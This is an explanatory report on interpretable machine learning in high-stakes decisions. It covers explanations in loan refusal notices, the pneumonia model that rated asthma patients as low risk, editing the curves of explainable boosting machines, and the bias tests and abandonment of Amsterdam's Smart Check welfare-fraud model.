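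These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The toy lender's first applicant has an income of 40,000, two late payments and nine years of credit history. The average applicant has an income of 50,000, one late payment and ten years of history. Suppose applicants who barely pass have, on average, an income of 60,000, one late payment and six years of history. The table shows the points for each input, before the lender subtracts the fixed 3 points.

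| Input | Applicant | All applicants | Gap | Applicants who just pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Late payments | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Years of credit history | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Total gap | | | −1.2 | | −1.3 |

This person did worst on late payments when compared with all applicants, but worst on income when compared with those who just passed. Their credit history was an advantage in the second comparison. Both comparisons describe the score accurately, and the lender may use either.

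The gaps in the first comparison are the same as this applicant's SHAP attributions and have the same weakness, which is that they do not add up to the 1.3 points the applicant was missing. The gaps in the second comparison do, so a lender that wants its reasons to point towards approval should compare applicants with people who just passed.

More complex models do not assign separate points to each input, so a lender needs another way to work out how much each input contributed to the score. SHAP is one option, but another tool could reasonably rank the reasons differently. LIME can give different reasons for the same applicant from one run to the next, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to state the actual reasons.

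Lenders can buy software for this task. FinRegLab, a US non-profit that tests new financial technology, worked with two Stanford professors to evaluate such tools. Their study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), updated earlier research (FinRegLab, 2022) and examined products from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools. It assessed transparency and fairness separately. A lender choosing a tool would need to do the same, because a tool that identifies the right reasons for one refusal may not help to find a disparity between groups.

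In a shorter paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues asked how explanation tools affect a lender's ability to find a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the same business purpose with smaller disparities. Under the effects test, a lender that ignored such an alternative risked legal trouble. The CFPB's 2026 rule weakens federal lending law's incentive to look for these alternatives, though lenders can still use the tools to find them.

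A lender can partly check a list of reasons with a version of the erasure test, by replacing a listed input with a typical value and running the model again. But a correct reason can fail this check. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has defaulted recently or paid late twice. For an applicant who has done both, replacing only one would not change the decision, although both are real reasons.

### Finding and contesting a mistake

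A short list of reasons is sometimes enough to reveal an error. If a lender gives "late payments" as a reason, an applicant who has never paid late will notice that something is wrong. But if an applicant has paid late once and the lender has counted two late payments, the applicant would have to see the data to find the mistake.

In the EU, people have a separate right to see their personal data and check that it is correct. The CJEU pointed out that this right covers a credit profile a company produced itself. CK could therefore demand the profile that Dun & Bradstreet had sent to the phone operator, as well as an explanation of it.

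Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to tell applicants if it based its decision on information from an outside source, such as a credit report. It must also disclose any credit score it used and up to four factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the person's credit. Applicants then know where to look for mistakes, and companies that supplied disputed information have to investigate it. The CFPB warns that disclosing these factors does not replace giving the reasons for the refusal, since the lender may have had reasons other than the credit score.

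Correcting an error does not guarantee approval. If both of the first applicant's late payments belonged to someone else, removing them would raise the score from −1.3 to −0.1, but the lender would still refuse the loan. Its next notice would probably list income as the first reason, and the applicant would still not know how much more they needed to earn.

Some mistakes are in the calculation rather than the data. CK could have confirmed that her date of birth and address were correct and still not known why one assessment rated her credit as very good and another as too poor for a phone contract. To find that kind of mistake, she needed a faithful explanation of the calculation, or a court that could examine it for her.

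### A lawful notice with no way forward

The toy lender's second applicant has an income of 20,000, no late payments and seven years of credit history. Compared with all applicants, they lose 1.5 points on income and 0.3 on credit history. The lender could give two reasons in its notice, "income" and "length of credit history". Both are specific and accurate, so the notice would meet the US requirements for stating reasons.

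If this applicant's income can rise by at most 10%, they have to wait 12 years to be approved. The notice leaves this out and looks much like one for someone who needs to earn only another 1,000, so the applicant facing the 12-year wait might keep reapplying with no chance of success.

An explanation in the form the CJEU suggested would be more informative. The lender could list the inputs it used and add that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 46,000. The applicant could then see how far they were from approval and might stop applying to this lender. But the explanation would still offer no recourse, because they cannot more than double their income. The GDPR right is meant to help people understand and contest a decision, and an explanation can help them do both without showing them anything they could change.

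Reasons given without amounts can still be useful to people who have realistic options, as they were in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiment, where every student could improve by taking courses. The second applicant has no such option and needs to know that, but neither a list of reasons nor a single counterfactual would show it.

The software Ustun and colleagues developed could prove this for a simple model, and a lender could tell the applicant so. The lender could also send the first applicant a few combinations of changes that would be enough, and say how long the offer would stand. At an online event the CFPB organised in October 2020 to improve refusal notices, some participants proposed telling applicants how to increase their chances next time, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook. US lenders may include such advice, but the rules on refusal notices require only the reasons.

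## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the best-known case of vetting a model before deployment, US researchers in the mid-1990s decided not to use their most accurate model on patients because a less accurate one had revealed a dangerous pattern in the data.

### The asthma rule

The project's goal was to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and safer for people who do not need to be in hospital.

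*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight, as the toy lender does. On another, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

Another program learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

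Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home without that treatment.

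Testing the model on patients held back from training could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight of the project's methods in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, training them on 9,847 patients and testing them on another 4,352. They mainly measured how many of the patients predicted to survive had died. A model that rated people with asthma as low risk would have done well on this measure, since most of them survived.

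The records also lacked information that the decision required, because they covered inpatients and could not show what would have happened to the same people at home. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) describes the records as data from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Sending people with asthma home at random to find out would have been unethical.

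Like the health score that predicted cost, the model predicted the wrong quantity for the decision it was meant to inform. It predicted the risk of death with the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know the risk without admission. Caruana points out that the same model would suit an insurer forecasting how many patients will survive, because the insurer can expect the usual treatment to continue.

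### Why the researchers rejected the network

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have tried to fix it by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, the network might have rated them as low risk.

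They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

Entering the same patient with and without asthma would have tested their assumption about the network but would not have revealed the patterns that nobody suspected.

### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a more flexible glass-box model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It has the form

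log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how the risk changes with one input, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer, whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. People can view each curve as a graph and each pair as a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

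A popular current version is the explainable boosting machine, the type of model that Amsterdam later tested for welfare checks and abandoned. Drawing on the descriptions by Caruana and colleagues and in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), we can outline the training in four steps:

1. The software takes one input, fits a small decision tree to the errors that the model still makes, and adds a small part of the result to that input's curve.
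2. It does the same for the next input and cycles through all of them many times. Because each step is small, the order of the inputs hardly matters.
3. It searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that would help to explain them, and keeps the most useful pairs. The pneumonia model has 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.
4. It repeats the training on random samples of the patients and averages the results. The variation between samples indicates how uncertain each part of a curve is.

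The curves measure risk in log-odds. If p is the probability of death, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. About 10% of the patients died, which corresponds to a baseline of −2.2. If a curve adds 1 for a particular patient, the total is −1.2 and the probability of death is

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.23

One point therefore raises the risk from about 10% to about 23%. A second point would raise it to about 45%.

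In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds 0.35 to the risk score, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both, and an average contribution from everything else, has a total score of about −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% risk of death. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, age subtracts 0.27 instead, and the risk is about 19%.

### What the curves revealed

The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. It had 46 inputs, including age, other illnesses, laboratory results and findings from chest X-rays. The table compares the AUCs of five models on this dataset and on a larger one, where the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret.

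| Model | Deaths from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The differences are small, but the GA2M did about as well as, or better than, the models that people cannot read. The table does not include the 1990s network, but that network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the GA2M.

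Like the rule, the GA2M predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Lengerich and colleagues later estimated from the same data that the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. For a patient who would otherwise have a predicted risk of 10%, asthma would lower the prediction to about 8%.

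These discoveries support the decision to reject the network, which was equally accurate and so had probably learned the same patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more intensive treatment also explained these patterns, but recommended investigating before changing the model.

Other curves revealed peculiarities in the records. For 91% of patients, the heart rate was recorded as zero, which meant nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. The age curve rose suddenly at 67 and 86 and fell after 100. The rise at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, while the fall after 100 might be due to chance, because so few patients were that old. The researchers could not tell from the curves which of these details were real.

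### Removing or redrawing a curve

An expert can remove the asthma effect by setting its curve to zero. Training centres every curve to average zero over all patients, so removing one does not change the average score. The expert can also redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk. For example, adding 0.5 for asthma would give an otherwise average patient a risk of about 15%. But the expert cannot tell from the data whether 0.5 is right, because the data cover only patients admitted to hospital.

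In the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data before training. He recommends keeping suspect inputs so that people can see and edit their effects. Without asthma, the model can express part of the same pattern through related inputs. For example, the curve for wheezing, one of the 46 inputs, might fall instead, and a reviewer would have more trouble recognising the problem.

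In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) developed GAM Changer, a program for editing a model's curves on screen. Working with a doctor, they used it on the same pneumonia model to remove the asthma effect, smooth the rise in risk around age 86, and give patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones.

The change for patients over 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and caused two additional false alarms, which reduced accuracy by 0.0004. Overall accuracy hardly changes when an edit affects few people, so it is a poor guide to whether such an edit is right. It can even be misleading, since removing the asthma effect makes predictions worse for patients who receive the usual treatment.

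A doctor on the team also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had trained it on 26,564 patients from a large hospital. Its predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103°F and 104°F (about 39.4°C to 40°C), possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The doctor flattened the dip so that these children would not appear healthier than they were.

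Some of the edits deliberately made false alarms more likely, because the doctor considered a missed case of sepsis worse. The team expected a large hospital to adapt the edited model for use, but the study did not measure whether the edits helped patients.

Experts outside medicine edit models too. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), researchers edited a model that predicts how far the ground slides sideways in an earthquake. They changed the curves for the inputs whose physical effects they understood, without retraining the model.

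Seven data scientists, four of them in finance, tried GAM Changer on a loan model. Two said they already had to remove strange patterns from their own models because otherwise the reasons on refusal notices could make no sense to applicants.

The seven participants disagreed about what to edit. The loan model gave lower scores to people with almost no debt, perhaps because they had little experience of borrowing. Five found this plausible. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because they thought applicants with no debt did not deserve a penalty. A third kept it, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that anyone could add "whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer records every edit for auditors to check, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot prevent harmful or dishonest changes.

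### Knowing which patterns are wrong

Doctors could easily question the asthma pattern because they already knew that asthma was dangerous. Most curves are harder to judge, as Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) found at the University Hospital Münster in Germany. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, they trained an explainable boosting machine on 15,589 intensive care stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving.

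Two senior doctors and the model's developer reviewed its 85 curves and pairs in four hours. They found problems with 33 and removed 18, including all five pairs. Thirteen contradicted medical knowledge and 17 were impossible to interpret, with some in both groups. The team removed five curves for a blood-clotting test because the hospital had changed its testing method in 2019, so the patterns from earlier years no longer applied.

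The review found real faults, but the reviewers also noticed that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. They were also more inclined to trust that the model had found something useful when a curve was hard to understand. Hegselmann and colleagues expected that other reviewers would often make different choices.

Asthma has also been associated with lower mortality in sepsis and COVID-19. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, 21.6% of patients with severe sepsis and stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a review of Spanish studies, found that the odds of dying from COVID-19 were 22% lower for people with asthma. Better treatment was probably the reason for the pattern in pneumonia. These differences alone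 do not show whether it was also the reason here or whether the patients differed in some other way, so each may need a new investigation.

### Different curves from the same data

The model a reviewer inspects may also be only one of several that predict about equally well but describe the data differently. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained additive models on ten datasets using different methods. On data about defendants scored by COMPAS, three methods had almost the same AUC, between 0.742 and 0.745, but one model showed no effect of race on reoffending and another showed a strong effect.

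The difference came partly from how the methods handle related inputs. The usual explainable boosting machine updates the curve for each input in turn, so it tends to spread an effect across related inputs. The version that showed no racial effect always updated the curve for the most useful input next. Such a model can leave the curve for race flat and rely on proxies for race instead, so a flat curve does not rule out racial bias.

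The same can happen with asthma. If part of its effect is in the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease, deleting the asthma curve leaves that part in the model. An effect can also move from a single curve into the grid for a pair of features without changing any prediction. For example, the asthma curve could be flat while the grid for asthma and age subtracts 0.22 for every patient with asthma. Caruana explains that the training method puts as much as it can into the single curves, which reduces this risk.

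Some methods also hide details that others show. In one intensive care dataset, missing oxygen measurements had been filled in with an average value. Doctors had mostly skipped the measurement for healthier patients, so the risk dropped sharply at exactly that value. The explainable boosting machine showed the drop, but a method that draws smooth curves hid it. But in artificial data where the true curve was smooth, the methods based on decision trees sometimes added jumps that did not exist.

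Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods overall, but a reviewer who finds a strange curve would benefit from checking whether another method produces it too. The asthma pattern passes this check, since Lengerich and colleagues found that it did not depend on the type of model.

### Models with thousands of curves

Reading a whole model is feasible with 85 curves but not with several thousand. The model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict hospital readmissions had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 curves and pairs. Reviewing them all at the Münster team's pace would take more than 200 hours.

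Caruana and colleagues instead presented the six most important curves for each of three patients. They estimated that fewer than a hundred curves usually matter for any one patient. One of the three had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 19 hospital stays in the past year. Showing only the most important curves for each patient helps a doctor understand one prediction, but someone vetting the model this way could miss a curve that is dangerous for a small group.

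Developers can reduce the number of inputs before training. The Münster team, which started with 1,423 inputs, warned that its selection might have removed important ones and made some problems impossible to detect. *Editable XAI* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis, dividing a large model into smaller parts that people can edit separately.

Software can also pick out curves for people to check. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), the language model GPT-4 went through a pneumonia model's curves one at a time and flagged surprising patterns, including one for creatinine, a blood measurement that indicates kidney problems. Lengerich and colleagues used statistical tests to find sudden jumps and places where a rising risk starts to fall. They found that very high creatinine went with a lower risk of death, probably because doctors treated these patients more intensively.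 These tests could not have flagged asthma, because a yes-or-no input has only two values and therefore no curve that could change direction.

The researchers also compared three sets of intensive care records collected at one hospital over three decades. Some of the suspicious jumps shrank, but the fall in risk at high creatinine levels grew stronger in the newest data. This change coincided with greater use of a treatment that takes over the work of the kidneys. Better care can make a model trained on newer records more misleading, so a hospital has to review its model again after retraining it.

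### The dispute over accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use glass-box models for important decisions instead of explaining models that nobody can read. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model completely. If it did, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, users cannot fully trust it or the model it describes.

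Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful inputs, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.

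Later comparisons partly support this. In Münster, the reviewed model had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.665 for a complex model using all 1,423 inputs. Chang and colleagues' results were more mixed, as the table of AUCs shows.

| Task | Explainable boosting machine | Random forest | Complex boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from pneumonia | 0.853 | 0.845 | 0.848 |
| Deaths in intensive care, older data | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.847 |
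| Deaths in intensive care, newer data | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.820 |
| Deaths of hospital patients | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.820 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.866 | 0.855 | 0.866 |

On average, the readable model performed no worse, but it scored 0.026 below the random forest on the older intensive care data. This version had only single-feature curves, so adding pairs of features might have narrowed the gap. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, describes explainable boosting machines as methods that "sacrifice accuracy for explainability". Rudin claims only that the sacrifice is not always necessary, so a few such cases do not refute the argument, but they do mean that a developer has to compare models on the task at hand.

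The pneumonia case leaves part of this dispute open. The 2015 comparison used the dataset on which the neural network had beaten logistic regression by only 0.02, so it does not show whether a GA2M could have closed the much larger gap on the other dataset, where the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

A feature attribution might also have exposed the asthma pattern in the neural network by listing asthma among the inputs that lowered a patient's predicted risk. Unlike attributions, the GA2M's curves are the model itself, so they show exactly how it computes risk, and a doctor who objects to one can have it removed without retraining the rest.

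## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, tested and abandoned

Amsterdam chose a glass-box model, like the pneumonia model, to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Doctors could see and remove a dangerous pattern in the pneumonia model, but Amsterdam found its model's bias by counting mistakes for different groups, not by reading the model's curves. The city abandoned the model when bias returned in a live pilot.

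### Rotterdam's unused bias test

Rotterdam had already shown what could go wrong. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by how likely they were to be breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, later obtained the model, which combined 500 decision trees and had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

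The model's code included a script for checking whether the score singled out particular groups, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had never used it. The city suspended the score in mid-2021, after about four years of use, saying that other internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. It gave the journalists the source code and the list of inputs in response to their first request, but agreed to hand over the model itself only in autumn 2022, after months of negotiations.

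They scored everyone in the training data twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and left everything else unchanged. Karvonen and Marks tested language models in much the same way, using the same CV under different names. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. The journalists did not know what investigators had found in each case, so they could not work out whether the score was wrong more often about women than about men.

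Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that people could have found the biases in Rotterdam's score by examining its inputs before it was used. That is plausible, since the model scored people on their language and neighbourhood. Finding bias this way would have been much harder in Amsterdam, where the inputs looked harmless.

### A readable model with 15 inputs

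When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a journalists' account of the project.

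In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a real problem in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

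Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that uses a readable curve to score each input, then adds up the scores. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, and a member of staff still made the final decision.

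The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled which of these cases were worth investigating, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. If staff had been harsher on one group, the model could learn to be harsher on it too. The cases were also unusual, because staff had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating, while in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

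### A trial without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged to see which flags were right, but their review had no effect on the applicants.

The results in May 2022 were worse than the team had hoped. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women, according to the Pulitzer Center.

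The team also measured the caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, but their overall bias was smaller by the city's measure.

### Four measures of the same mistakes

How biased the model was depended on how the city counted the model's mistakes. The table shows four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated for the original model. The percentages are as published, and the approximate counts apply them to 10,000 applicants from each group.

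| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 3,458 of 10,000 (34.58%) | 5,304 of 10,000 (53.04%) |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 1,370 of 10,000 (13.70%) | 1,768 of 10,000 (17.68%) |
| Flags that were wrong | 1,370 of 3,458 (39.60%) | 1,768 of 5,304 (33.33%) |
| False positive rate: flagged, among people not worth investigating | 1,370 of 5,298 (25.86%) | 1,768 of 4,029 (43.88%) |

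The city chose the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the third because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency and too little on the effect on vulnerable groups.

Non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off by the city's measure. They were 70% worse off by the false positive rate, which is calculated only among applicants who should not have been flagged, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants belonged to that group. But Dutch applicants were worse off by the share of flags that were wrong. Applicants from either group could therefore cite accurate figures to argue that they were treated unfairly. Northpointe and ProPublica had a similar dispute about COMPAS.

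A better model could reduce these gaps, but it could not remove all four. The reason is that the groups differ in how many people are worth investigating. The published percentages imply a share of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If p is this share, then

false positive rate = (share flagged × share of flags that are wrong) / (1 − p)

The numerator is the city's measure. If two groups have the same share flagged and the same share of wrong flags, they also have the same result on that measure. But p differs between them, so dividing by 1 − p gives different false positive rates, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

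Suppose the model flagged 4,000 of 10,000 people in each group, 1,500 of them wrongly. The first three measures would be equal, but the false positive rate would be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. To give both groups a rate of 30%, the model would have to wrongly flag 1,589 Dutch applicants and 1,209 non-Dutch ones, which would make the city's measure unequal.

The arithmetic doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. With 4,000 flags and 1,500 mistakes in each group, all four gaps would be smaller than in the real model, although this would require a model that judged Dutch applicants more accurately.

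The 47% and 60% shares also depend on staff judgement. If staff were quicker to find fault with applications from non-Dutch people, the true share for that group is lower than 60%, and some flags counted as correct were mistakes. This bias would not show up in any of the four measures, because they all use the same labels.

### Giving past cases different weights

The team tried to remove the bias against non-Dutch and non-Western applicants by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases.

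For example, in an invented set of 1,000 past cases, staff labelled 45% of the Western applicants and 60% of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating, or 51% overall. The developer chooses weights that bring both groups to 51%.

| Group | Cases | Worth investigating | Weight of these cases | Weight of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 600 | 270 | 0.51 / 0.45 = 1.13 | 0.49 / 0.55 = 0.89 |
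| Non-Western | 400 | 240 | 0.51 / 0.60 = 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.40 = 1.23 |

In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label. Inputs that merely indicate nationality are therefore less useful to a model trained on these data. The developer needs people's nationalities to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not take nationality as an input.

On the trial applications, this seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants were now almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and so were Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

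The model was as likely as before to flag men wrongly, because the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew much larger. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap also widened. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

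Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model can treat migrants and non-migrants equally on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. As more characteristics are combined, the number of groups grows quickly and each contains fewer people, so bias becomes harder to detect.

### The live pilot

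The city then ran a pilot of Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Unlike the trial, the pilot could lead to real investigations. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry in the national Algorithm Register, gives April to July 2023 but lists September as the end date.

Sources also disagree about the caseworkers' role. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old check, so the city could no longer compare the biases of the two on the same applications. According to the register, an enforcement officer checked each flag before any full investigation began.

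The model failed on both of the city's main criteria. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and an investigation was hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals.

The unusual training data probably explain the extra investigations. Suppose that half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of live applications were, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56, the threshold, means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Multiplying these by 7/93 gives the odds for live applications, about 0.096 to 1. An application that just reached the threshold would therefore have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. The 7% is a rough guide, because it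 is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, not the share that had problems.

Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction used weights based on past cases and may have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023.

Chance may also have contributed to the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them all, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men, a difference of 16 people that could easily be random. The journalists did not publish a margin of error, so the gap is weak evidence that the model would have kept disadvantaging women, though better evidence that the city could not rely on the equal results from the earlier trial.

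A second trial on new applications, with no consequences for the applicants, might have revealed the same problems at less risk to them. The city had tested the reweighted model on the applications from the first trial, the same ones it had used to discover the bias.

### The decision to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' overview, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, puts the end of the project in autumn 2024.) He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

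Some of the team wanted to continue. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought another 12 months of testing and refinement might have been enough, but accepted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated.

After stopping the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, and that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied to them too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

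### What readability contributed

Smart Check's curves could show how an input affected the score, but not which people it affected. Suppose one curve adds 0.5 to the score of anyone with at least three addresses on file, and 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 20% of Dutch applicants have that many. Although the curve looks neutral, it raises the average score of non-Dutch applicants by 0.1 more than that of Dutch applicants. The curve doesn't show this difference, because it depends on who applies.

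Someone who also has the applicants' nationalities can use the curves to find the source of such a gap. In a model that only adds up curves, the difference between two groups' average scores is

Σ (average of fⱼ in group A − average of fⱼ in group B)

where fⱼ is the curve for input j. Each term shows exactly how much one input contributes. The team could then have flattened a curve, as the doctors did with asthma. Lighthouse Reports describes no such edit, only reweighting, which developers can do with models that nobody can read.

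Even this calculation explains only a difference in scores. To find out whether the higher scores are mistakes, someone has to investigate the applications and compare the results. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees and was too complicated to read. The journalists could still learn which characteristics raised the score by changing them one at a time, but they lacked data on outcomes.

In Amsterdam, the journalists did get such data. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. This arrangement required some trust, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier figures exactly. But it let outsiders check the model's mistakes about different groups, which they could not have done with the curves alone.

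Another purpose of readability is to let people understand and contest a decision. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) advised cities on this after studying the Rotterdam case for Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. They concluded that Rotterdam's method was too complex and that cities may use algorithms to select welfare recipients for review only under strict conditions.

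They illustrated this with two letters. In the first, the city tells a resident that it selected them because their age is between two limits and they live in a certain type of household. In the second, it says that a certain number of decision trees selected them because of their age and others because of their housing. The resident can check and dispute the reasons in the first letter, but can do little with those in the second. Smart Check could have provided reasons closer to those in the first, although a sum of 15 contributions is still more complicated than two criteria.

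The committee also recommended regularly investigating a random sample of people. Unlike past investigations, a random sample shows how common problems are among people whom neither staff nor a model suspects. In Rotterdam, about half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample.

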